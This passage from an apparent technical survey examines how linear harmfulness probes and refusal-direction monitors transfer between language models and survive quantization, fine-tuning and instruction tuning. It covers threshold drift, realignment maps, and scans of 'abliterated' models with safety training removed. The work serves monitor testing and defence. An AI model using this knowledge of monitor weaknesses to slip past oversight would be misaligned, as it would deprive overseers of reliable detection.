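The gate didn't increase refusals of harmless requests in any of these models, but the detector had been trained on similar requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Falcon-Mamba with the gate refused 46.3%. A much simpler program, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, stopped attacks equally well and refused 47.5% of them. The steering therefore adds no protection beyond the detector. Each gate used the model's own refusal direction, so the table shows that the design works across architectures, but not that a direction transferred between models.

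Bosco and Srinivasan transferred a harmfulness detector, in the form of a direction, from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba and compared it with a direction computed directly from Falcon-Mamba's activations. Both methods used the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts from the target, one to fit the map between the models and the other to compute the direction. The test used a category of harm absent from those prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts and the direct one 62.8%. The advantage disappeared on kinds of harm that the labelled prompts covered. Because fitting the map used labelled harmful and harmless prompts, the experiment tests transfer with few labels rather than none.

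### Directions for single categories and ordinary words

One general safety direction might work by making every prompt blander. Poppi and colleagues therefore computed separate directions for six categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. Using the benchmark's labels to choose the direction for each prompt produced fewer unsafe images than using the general direction, and the images matched their prompts about as well. Averaging all six directions gave an intermediate result. Matching the direction to the category evidently helps, although a deployed system would need a classifier to identify the category.

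A stricter test would apply each direction to prompts from every category. If the violence direction reduces violent images much more than sexual ones, and the sexual-content direction does the reverse, the transferred directions are specific to their categories. If each direction reduces both equally, they probably represent something more general, such as how tame a scene is.

The method also works outside safety. Poppi and colleagues used it to remove named celebrities and brands from images, but they give only example pictures as evidence. Murphy and Brostow measured its effect on ordinary words. For each word, they computed the vector that most increases a model's tendency to write it. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. They repeated this for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families.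 Steering with a transferred vector changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words much as the target's own vector did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle layers. When they shuffled the pairing of words before fitting the rotation, the correlation was zero or below.

Murphy and Brostow's word vectors also steer image generators. When vectors for ordinary nouns were carried from language models into SDXL's text encoders with a rotation, SDXL drew a different object from the one in the prompt in 55% of images. SDXL's own vectors did this in 89% of images, and the controls in at most 0.2%. The rotated vectors thus had about 62% of the effect of SDXL's own, and vectors carried over with a ridge map had 74%. Poppi and colleagues' safety directions, carried over from Llama with a ridge map, achieved 85% to 96% of the reduction that the targets' own safety directions did. These percentages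 are higher, but the generators and measures differ, and on two of the four generators a random vector accounted for much of the reduction. A fair comparison would use the same map and generator for safety directions and ordinary nouns, at equal side effects.

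## When the second model is an updated version of the first

Developers often update a model by training it further on new examples or compressing it to save memory. The new version starts from the old weights, so it inherits the old coordinate system, and it usually keeps the same width, number of layers and tokenizer. The tester can therefore run the old probe unchanged and only has to measure how far the update has moved the concept. If the probe still works, this is weaker evidence of convergence than a successful transfer between unrelated models, because the update may have left the representation unchanged.

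### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, such as 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, called an adapter. Duan trained three adapters per model, for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information. Three more updates merged these adapters permanently into W. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on top of 4-bit weights.

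Duan trained probes for four tasks: recognizing harmful requests, text containing personal information, high-stakes situations (in examples written from templates) and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained each probe five times, on different subsets of the data. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 results.

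| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

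The gap between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on using 0.05 as the cutoff for a large drop. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, large drops occurred in less than 7% of the quantized cases and more than 35% of the cases for each kind of fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos found the same contrast, with smaller losses for probes that use distances to anchors.

The 2,520 results are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be, though. The five versions of each probe share most of their training data, and all the fine-tuning results come from eight adapters. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the merged versions add little evidence. Duan considers QLoRA especially damaging. But the QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA row also includes adapters trained on general instructions and privacy data, so the training data could explain the difference.

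The loss also depended strongly on the task.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change | Change in detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

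These figures include the quantized models. After fine-tuning alone, large drops occurred in at least 82% of cases for personal information and at least half for harmful requests, but at most 12% for XSTest. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature that fine-tuning displaces easily. AUROC also changes slowly near 1, which explains part of the contrast. If scores are normally distributed, losing a fifth of the separation between two classes lowers an AUROC of 0.993 by about 0.02 and one of 0.848 by about 0.05.

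Other studies found smaller losses for harmful requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA and measured a median change of about −0.009 at the layer where the original probe worked best. Duan counted all six layers, including some a developer would not have chosen. Shire and Kim found losses of up to 0.106 at other layers in updates that developers had released, but in eight of ten tests the loss at even the worst layer was less than 0.05. The choice of layer therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

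### Predicting which probes to recheck

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC from information available before testing the updated model. Predictions based only on the model, task, type of update and layer had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual changes. Adding the probe's original performance and its margin above the usable minimum raised this to 0.681. Adding geometric features, such as the distance between the two classes and the spread within them, raised it to 0.703. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the first four variables.

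The predictor also worked on types of update that were not in its training data, with a correlation of 0.717, compared with 0.581 for a table of past averages. This test was easier than it sounds because when Duan left out ordinary LoRA, the training data still included merged LoRA, which gives almost identical results. On a model that was not in its training data, the predictor barely beat the table (0.669 against 0.643). A developer could use such predictions to decide which probes to recheck first, but not as a substitute for rechecking.

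### Realigning the activations without labels

In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The models still encoded the concepts, but fine-tuning had moved them away from the old probes' directions. The repair therefore maps the new activations back to the old ones:

1. Collect unlabelled prompts that do not appear in the probe's test data.
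2. Run them through the old and the updated model, and store both activations for each prompt at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation into the old one for the same prompt. Use this map for every probe at that layer.
4. For each new request, apply A to the updated model's activation and give the result to the frozen probe.
5. Check the repaired probe on labelled prompts. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

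Duan does not specify how to fit A. Ridge regression and Procrustes are the obvious choices, as with unrelated models. The developer must keep the old model, or at least its activations on the chosen prompts.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need it, and the map repaired all of the other 111. The success criterion is lenient, but recovery was nearly complete for the two tasks that matter most here. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Probes for harmful requests returned to at least 0.954, slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse. The same map worked for probes on different tasks, which suggests that fine-tuning had shifted the activations in general rather than harmfulness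 in particular.

The old threshold can fail after realignment even when the AUROC is good. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then realigned the updated activations in 27 tests. The false-alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. One likely reason for the ridge regression result is that the method pulls its predictions toward the average, which changes how many scores pass a fixed threshold.

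### How far instruction tuning turns a direction

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to answer requests. In the models Tsatsos tested, instruction tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by 17 to 34 degrees, and training on the answers of a stronger reasoning model (distillation) rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos also computed 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the harmfulness direction, so the effect was not specific to harmfulness.

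The angle poorly predicts how much the old probes degrade. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a direction that is off by an angle θ would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation evidently happened at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score.

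Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a much larger rotation in one of four small models. The table compares directions computed from each base model, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with directions computed from its instruction-tuned version. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts caught when 1% of harmless ones are wrongly flagged.

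| Model family | Rotation | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | Detection rate, own direction | Detection rate, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75% | 18% |

In three families, the base model's direction lost at most 0.010 AUROC. In Gemma-3 it lost 0.057 and missed most of the harmful prompts that the instruction-tuned model's own direction caught. Instruction tuning had moved the signal without erasing it. It is unclear why only Gemma-3 behaved this way. The missed detections don't depend on how one measures the angle, but the 73-degree figure may depend on the units, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate an angle between unscaled activations. In one of Tsatsos's models, the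 unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the training prompts.

### Why AUROC can hide lost detections

AUROC gives every harmless prompt equal weight, while the detection rate at 1% false alarms depends on the few with the highest scores. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmless prompts score below every harmful prompt and the other 20 score above all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but a 1% false alarm rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to lie among those 20 prompts and the monitor detects none of the harmful ones.

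Even without such outliers, the detection rate falls faster than AUROC. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their means lie d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

detection rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Gemma-3's two AUROCs, 0.979 and 0.922, correspond to separations of 2.88 and 2.01. The second formula then gives detection rates of 71% and 37%. The actual rate fell further, to 17.5%, presumably because some harmless prompts scored unusually high with the base model's direction. The test used 750 harmless prompts, so the seven or eight highest scores determined the threshold. By the usual formula for retained performance, the base model's direction kept 88% of the AUROC above chance, but it kept only 23% of the detections.

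A released update can also change how often a probe raises false alarms, even when the probe's ranking of inputs hardly changes. Shire and Kim froze the probe and its threshold in 18 tests on 16 public updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | AUROC | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
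| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 1% to below 0.1% | 74% to 37% |

Here the update shifted the scores past a fixed threshold or away from it, and a new threshold can bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%. Resetting the threshold would not help in Gemma-3, because Llorente-Saguer had already set it on the instruction-tuned model's own scores.

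### Scanning a modified model

A developer who downloads a model may not know whether somebody has modified it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks whether the model's activations still separate harmful from harmless content. The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. One pair, for example, has a request to build an explosive device and a request to build a birdhouse. The scanner computes a direction for each concept and projects the activations onto it. It then measures separation by dividing the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, and a value below 2 suggests that safety training is missing. The scanner can also compare the direction with a stored one from the original model.

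Messenger tested 14 models, including base models, "abliterated" ones (with the refusal direction removed from the weights) and versions fine-tuned to comply with everything. To check the thresholds, Messenger classified each model using thresholds recalculated from the other 13. Ten of the 14 models (71%) were classified correctly. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 42% to 92%.

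| Model | Separation | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |

The measurements are also imprecise. The program measures separation on the same 32 prompts that define the direction, which makes the result too high. In 26 of 42 measurements, the 95% interval included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger reports that comparison with the original model detects the abliterated Gemma, but at the layer the scanner had selected, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits of 0.8 and 20%.

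Messenger takes the low separation in base models to mean that they never learned to represent harmful and harmless content differently. Tsatsos's results contradict this, since a probe on the same Llama-3.1-8B base model reached an AUROC of 0.908 on XSTest. Under the formula above, a separation of 0.69 would give an AUROC of only 0.69. The scanner's method is cruder than Tsatsos's fitted probe, so it may miss a signal that is present.

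DarkIdol separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original model but answers nearly all of them, so a scan cannot replace a test of behavior. The signal that a harmfulness monitor needs may still be present in a model that no longer refuses.

### Which updates call for a new test

For quantization, a quick check on stored prompts seems sufficient. Large drops were rare, and in Messenger's test, storing Llama's weights in 4 bits changed the separation by only 4%.

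A full test is needed after any fine-tuning, however brief, and whenever a developer releases an instruction-tuned model or a new version, or changes the chat template. Shire and Kim found the largest shifts in the false-alarm rate after 25 training steps, not after 400. Fine-tuning on safety data moved the rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as fine-tuning on general instructions did. Later stages of training on an already instruction-tuned model had smaller effects, and the rate changed by less than a quarter in four such updates.

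The test involves running the labelled prompts from the original validation through both versions of the model and training a new probe on the updated model for comparison. Testing a monitor that reads the model's answers also requires new answers and labels, and its performance may drop more after the update. Duan found that in 12 cases such monitors lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for monitors that read prompts.

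The number of harmless prompts matters as much as the number of harmful ones. Duan's larger test sets had about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant one or two false alarms. With 2,000 harmless prompts, the same rate means 20 false alarms, and its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

Running frozen probes for unrelated concepts as well can show whether the update affected safety in particular. If those probes lose as much performance as the harmfulness probe, the update has probably shifted the activations in general, and a single realignment map may fix all the probes. The ratio r_CKA can't replace this test because it doesn't measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

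## Predicting whether a monitor will transfer, and setting its threshold

A developer with several old monitors, or several models to choose from, would like to predict which transfers are worth trying. Similarity scores are the obvious way to do this because they need no labels and little computing time, but they are useful only if probes transfer better between pairs of models with higher scores. Even then, a probe that ranks requests correctly on the new model may need a new threshold to raise alarms at an acceptable rate.

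### Similarity and transfer in the same small models

A small study posted on the forum LessWrong measured both. Its author ran 10,000 general texts through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and computed debiased CKA between nine layers of one model and nine layers of another.

| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
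| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |

None of 500 shuffles produced a score as high as the real ones, so even the low scores reflect something the models share. The author then fitted linear maps on general text for the first two pairs and used them to transfer probes. Within Llama, a probe for sports news was 97% accurate, almost matching the larger model's own probe (98.6%). Between Gemma and Qwen, it was 71% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. A sentiment probe worked moderately well within Llama but no better than guessing between Gemma and Qwen.

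The forecast was right, but it covered only two cases. The Llama models also share a tokenizer and a developer, so anyone could have guessed the result without computing CKA. For toxicity, the one task related to safety, accuracy was 74% within Llama and 64% between families, a modest gap for such different CKA scores. Transfer between families isn't always weak, either, since Lee and Kondor's toxicity probe transferred well from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B.

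### Where the forecast fails

Distinguishing related models from unrelated ones is easier than predicting which probes will transfer. CKA did not reliably predict transfer among the six models that Bakker and Louizos used for safety monitoring. However, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 20 open-weight models, pairs with similar representations of harmless prompts tend to share safety failures.

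CKA's formula gives the same score whichever model comes first, so it can't predict when transfer will work in one direction but fail in the other. For example, Kim and Han's probes transferred well from Gemma-2-9B to Mistral-7B, but probes from the other models did much worse on Gemma.

The same asymmetry appears when a safety intervention moves between kinds of input. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain outputs, in models that accept both text and images. After they trained LLaVA-1.5 on text alone, 0.4% of harmful requests made through images still succeeded, whereas after they trained it on images alone, 13.9% of harmful written requests did. Concentrating the image training on the parts of the network that most affected written requests lowered the latter figure to 1.4%. The outcome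 therefore depended on the direction of transfer and the training method, as well as on how the model represents text and images. However, the experiment transferred a change in behavior between input types within one model, and did not test whether a monitor transfers between models.

Among the 14 language models Usama and Chang tested, the average CKA between two models was 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 on problems where their answers differed. It was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong. The number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair, which affects plain CKA, so the exact differences may be unreliable. Still, these figures are no evidence that high CKA goes with agreement about the answer.

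They also trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly and applied it to another. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. A tester would have expected much better accuracy from the high CKA in the models' earlier layers. In a separate comparison, untrained copies of the models had higher CKA than the trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so ranking candidates by raw CKA would favor untrained networks.

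Geometry also added little to Duan's forecasts of which probes would deteriorate after an update.

### Neighbor overlap as an alternative

Nearest-neighbor overlap may be a better predictor. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, built a compatibility score called COMPASS from it. The score multiplies two numbers:

- *Ease* is the overlap between the two models in question, with ten neighbors per input.
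- *Ceiling* estimates how much agreement a model's type of training allows, from its average overlap with a library of other models.

The COMPASS experiments cover two ways of combining models. The first connects an image model to a text model with a small adapter, and success means finding the right caption for an image. The second averages the weights of two image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model, and success means keeping their original accuracy. Neither experiment involves a safety monitor or a frozen probe.

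COMPASS's rank correlation with success at finding captions was 0.91 across 72 pairs, and its rank correlation with retained accuracy was 0.70 across 392 merged classifiers. A separate comparison used the same inputs and procedure for choosing layers for several similarity measures.

| Measure | Correlation with caption retrieval | Correlation with accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.82 | 0.42 |
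| Procrustes similarity | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| RSA | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Neighbor overlap has a large advantage over CKA for captions, but the experiment may favor it. Gröger and colleagues chose the pair of layers with the highest neighbor overlap before fitting each adapter, so the measure helped determine the outcome it was used to predict. CKA also did better in their main experiment, with a correlation of 0.63. For merging, most of the variation was between base models. Among merges from a single base model, the median correlation for COMPASS was only 0.28.

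A tester can't apply COMPASS directly to monitors, because the formula for its ceiling depends on the task. A higher average overlap with other models raises the ceiling for captions but lowers it for merging, because classifiers from unusual base models merged better. Nobody has established which version, if either, suits probes. The ease score doesn't require choosing a version, but like CKA, it gives the same value for both directions of transfer.

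In the small study by Cárdenas Piepereit, CKA predicted better than neighbor overlap whether activations could be translated between models. For three pairs of generative models, networks trained to translate activations picked the right match from 20 questions 45% to 50% of the time. From Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5, the rate was 5%, which is chance. CKA was at most 0.015 for this failing pair and at least 0.16 for the others, but the failing pair's neighbor overlap of 0.18 to 0.30 fell largely within the others' range of 0.19 to 0.43. Neither measure explains why inserting the translated activations during text generation had an effect in only one of the three pairs that passed this test.

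A similarity score can help a tester decide which transfer to try first, but the evidence is too mixed for a low score to be a good reason to skip one. Scoring similarity first also saves less work for monitors than for adapters. Gröger and colleagues needed 29 model runs and about 21 minutes to score every combination of 19 image models and 10 text models, compared with an estimated 86 to 102 hours to build and test all 190 adapters. Transferring a linear probe uses much the same stored activations as the similarity score and takes little extra computing, so the score can mainly save the tester from running the labelled test.

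### The same ranking with nine times the false alarms

Even if a transferred probe passes that test with a high AUROC, the old threshold may still be useless. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state formally in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that strictly increasing changes to the score scale do not affect AUROC, but a threshold is a fixed point on that scale.

In this example, scores for both harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On the source model, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 2.5, so a threshold of 2.33 produces 1% false alarms. On target A, every score is 1 point higher than on the source. On target B, harmless requests score the same as on target A, but harmful ones average 2.5, as on the source.

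| | Source | Target A, old threshold | Target A, new threshold | Target B, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score, harmful | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| False alarms | 1% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests detected | 57% | 88% | 57% | 20% |

With 10,000 harmless requests a day, the old threshold would cause about 920 false alarms on target A instead of 100. The detection rate also rises from 57% to 88%, so a tester who checked only harmful prompts would conclude that the monitor had improved.

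Correcting the threshold for target A requires no labels. The tester runs ordinary requests through the target model, sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. If a few of those requests are harmful, the threshold will be slightly too high. For example, if 0.5% are harmful and all score above the threshold, only half of the flagged 1% are false alarms. The monitor then misses more harmful requests than necessary, but the false-alarm rate stays within its limit.

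The same procedure gives target B the same threshold because the harmless scores are identical. But the monitor detects 57% of harmful requests on one model and 20% on the other, and collecting more harmless data would not show this difference.

### Choosing the harmless requests

The requests used to set a threshold must resemble the traffic the monitor will screen. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect jailbreak prompts in each of four chat models. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then reset them on about 1,000 harmless requests from real users. The detection rates below are averages over 12 kinds of jailbreak prompt.

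| Model | AUROC | False alarms on real users, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, reset for 5% | Detected, reset for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

Resetting the thresholds brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but it also showed that the high detection rates had depended on too many false alarms. The Dolly thresholds were too low partly because the probes' harmless training examples also included Dolly prompts, so the probes gave such prompts unusually low scores. A tester should therefore avoid setting a threshold on data that resembles the training set. The errors in this experiment came entirely from the change in texts, because each probe stayed on its own model,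 whereas transferring a probe changes the model as well.

The number of requests matters too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless cases can certify a false-alarm limit. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among m harmless cases. If that threshold let through more than a share α of false alarms, all m cases would have had to fall below the top α of harmless scores by luck. The chance of that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For this to be no more than 5%,

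m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

A 5% limit needs at least 59 harmless cases, and a 1% limit needs at least 299. A limit of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, would need at least about 6,000. With more cases than the minimum, the tester can usually certify a lower threshold that detects more.

The cases also have to be independent, so a thousand prompts written from 20 templates provide far less information than a thousand unrelated ones. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

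The tester must also decide whether to count false alarms per request or per conversation. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless conversations that contain ten requests. To control the rate per conversation, the tester should take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold using those scores.

### What a new threshold can't repair

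Resetting a probe's threshold doesn't change how it ranks examples, so it can't fix a poor ranking. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports this problem in probes moved between two safety benchmarks for models that accept images. The old thresholds were set for 5% false alarms, but the actual rate reached 79.5%. After the thresholds were reset on harmless examples, average detection rates were only 6% to 14%. Even thresholds chosen with the test labels gave no more than 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark detected 34% to 89%. The moved probes had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67, so no threshold could have worked well.

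A high AUROC doesn't guarantee detections either. One of Gao's monitors predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in the material it was reading. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In a milder case, the direction from Gemma-3's base model kept most of its AUROC after instruction tuning but less than a quarter of its detections.

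*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes on models changed by fine-tuning. Moving a probe's threshold to the 95th percentile of its scores on harmless inputs improved accuracy in many cases and lowered it in some. Most of these thresholds still did worse than the best threshold chosen with labels. This method sets only the false-alarm rate, so accuracy can fall if the probe misses more harmful inputs.

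Unlabelled traffic doesn't solve the problem, even if it includes harmful requests. Afrin and Shihab prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data can't guarantee correct probabilities on the target without further assumptions. Two targets can produce the same inputs and scores but differ in which inputs are positive. Any method must be wrong by at least 0.25, on average, on one of them. Their experiments concern language models that grade answers, but the proof applies to any score.

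The tester needs labelled harmful examples to measure the detection rate. For a monitor that reads requests, the old labelled prompts are enough. A detection rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 harmful prompts and 2.5 with 400. The tester should report results for each kind of harmful prompt separately, because detection can be much lower on one kind than on average. Tehabsim and colleagues' probe for Llama-2 had an average detection rate of 71% at the 5% setting, but it detected only 0.2% of one of the 12 kinds, despite an AUROC of 0.88 on that kind.

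### The order of the checks

A sensible order starts with the checks that can end the test with little effort and finishes with those that need new labels or generated answers.

| Step | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the probe with a word-count classifier on the source model | Old training labels and new matched pairs | Writing and reviewing the pairs |
| 2. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models | General text, harmful requests and harmless requests | One pass per text through each model |
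| 3. Compute neighbor overlap and debiased CKA, with shuffled baselines | Activations from step 2 | Seconds to minutes of computing |
| 4. Carry the probe across | Activations from step 2 | Fitting one linear map, or computing distances to anchors |
| 5. Set the threshold | Ordinary requests, at least 299 for a 1% limit and preferably thousands | Collecting realistic traffic |
| 6. Measure AUROC and detection rate, and train a fresh probe for comparison | Labelled examples run through the target model | Nothing new for requests; new answers and labels for a monitor that reads answers |
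| 7. Repeat steps 4 and 6 for neighboring and unrelated concepts | A source probe and labelled pairs for each concept | More pairs to write for every concept |
| 8. Steer the target model | Generated answers, random directions and a judge of safety and coherence | The most computing, plus checking the judge |

If the probe does no better than word counts in step 1, the tester can stop before using the target model. The tester should use step 3 only to prioritize sources or layers. Before step 4, the tester can also compare candidate probes on other labelled source models and check that the anchors cover the concept, or compute the in-span fraction for a map restricted to a bank of probes. These checks need no labels from the target.

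A developer who only wants a working alarm can stop after step 6. Step 7 tests whether the models share the safety concept in particular, and step 8 tests whether the target model acts on it.

Step 6 also limits how much work transfer can save, because anyone with enough labelled examples to test the old probe can train a new one on them. Transfer saves labelling when a reliable test needs far fewer labels than training a good probe does. A test with 300 matched pairs uses 600 labelled prompts. Based on Wu and Wei's figures for true and false statements, a good transferred probe could save thousands of labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but on the 72-billion-parameter model the test could need more labels than a new probe would.
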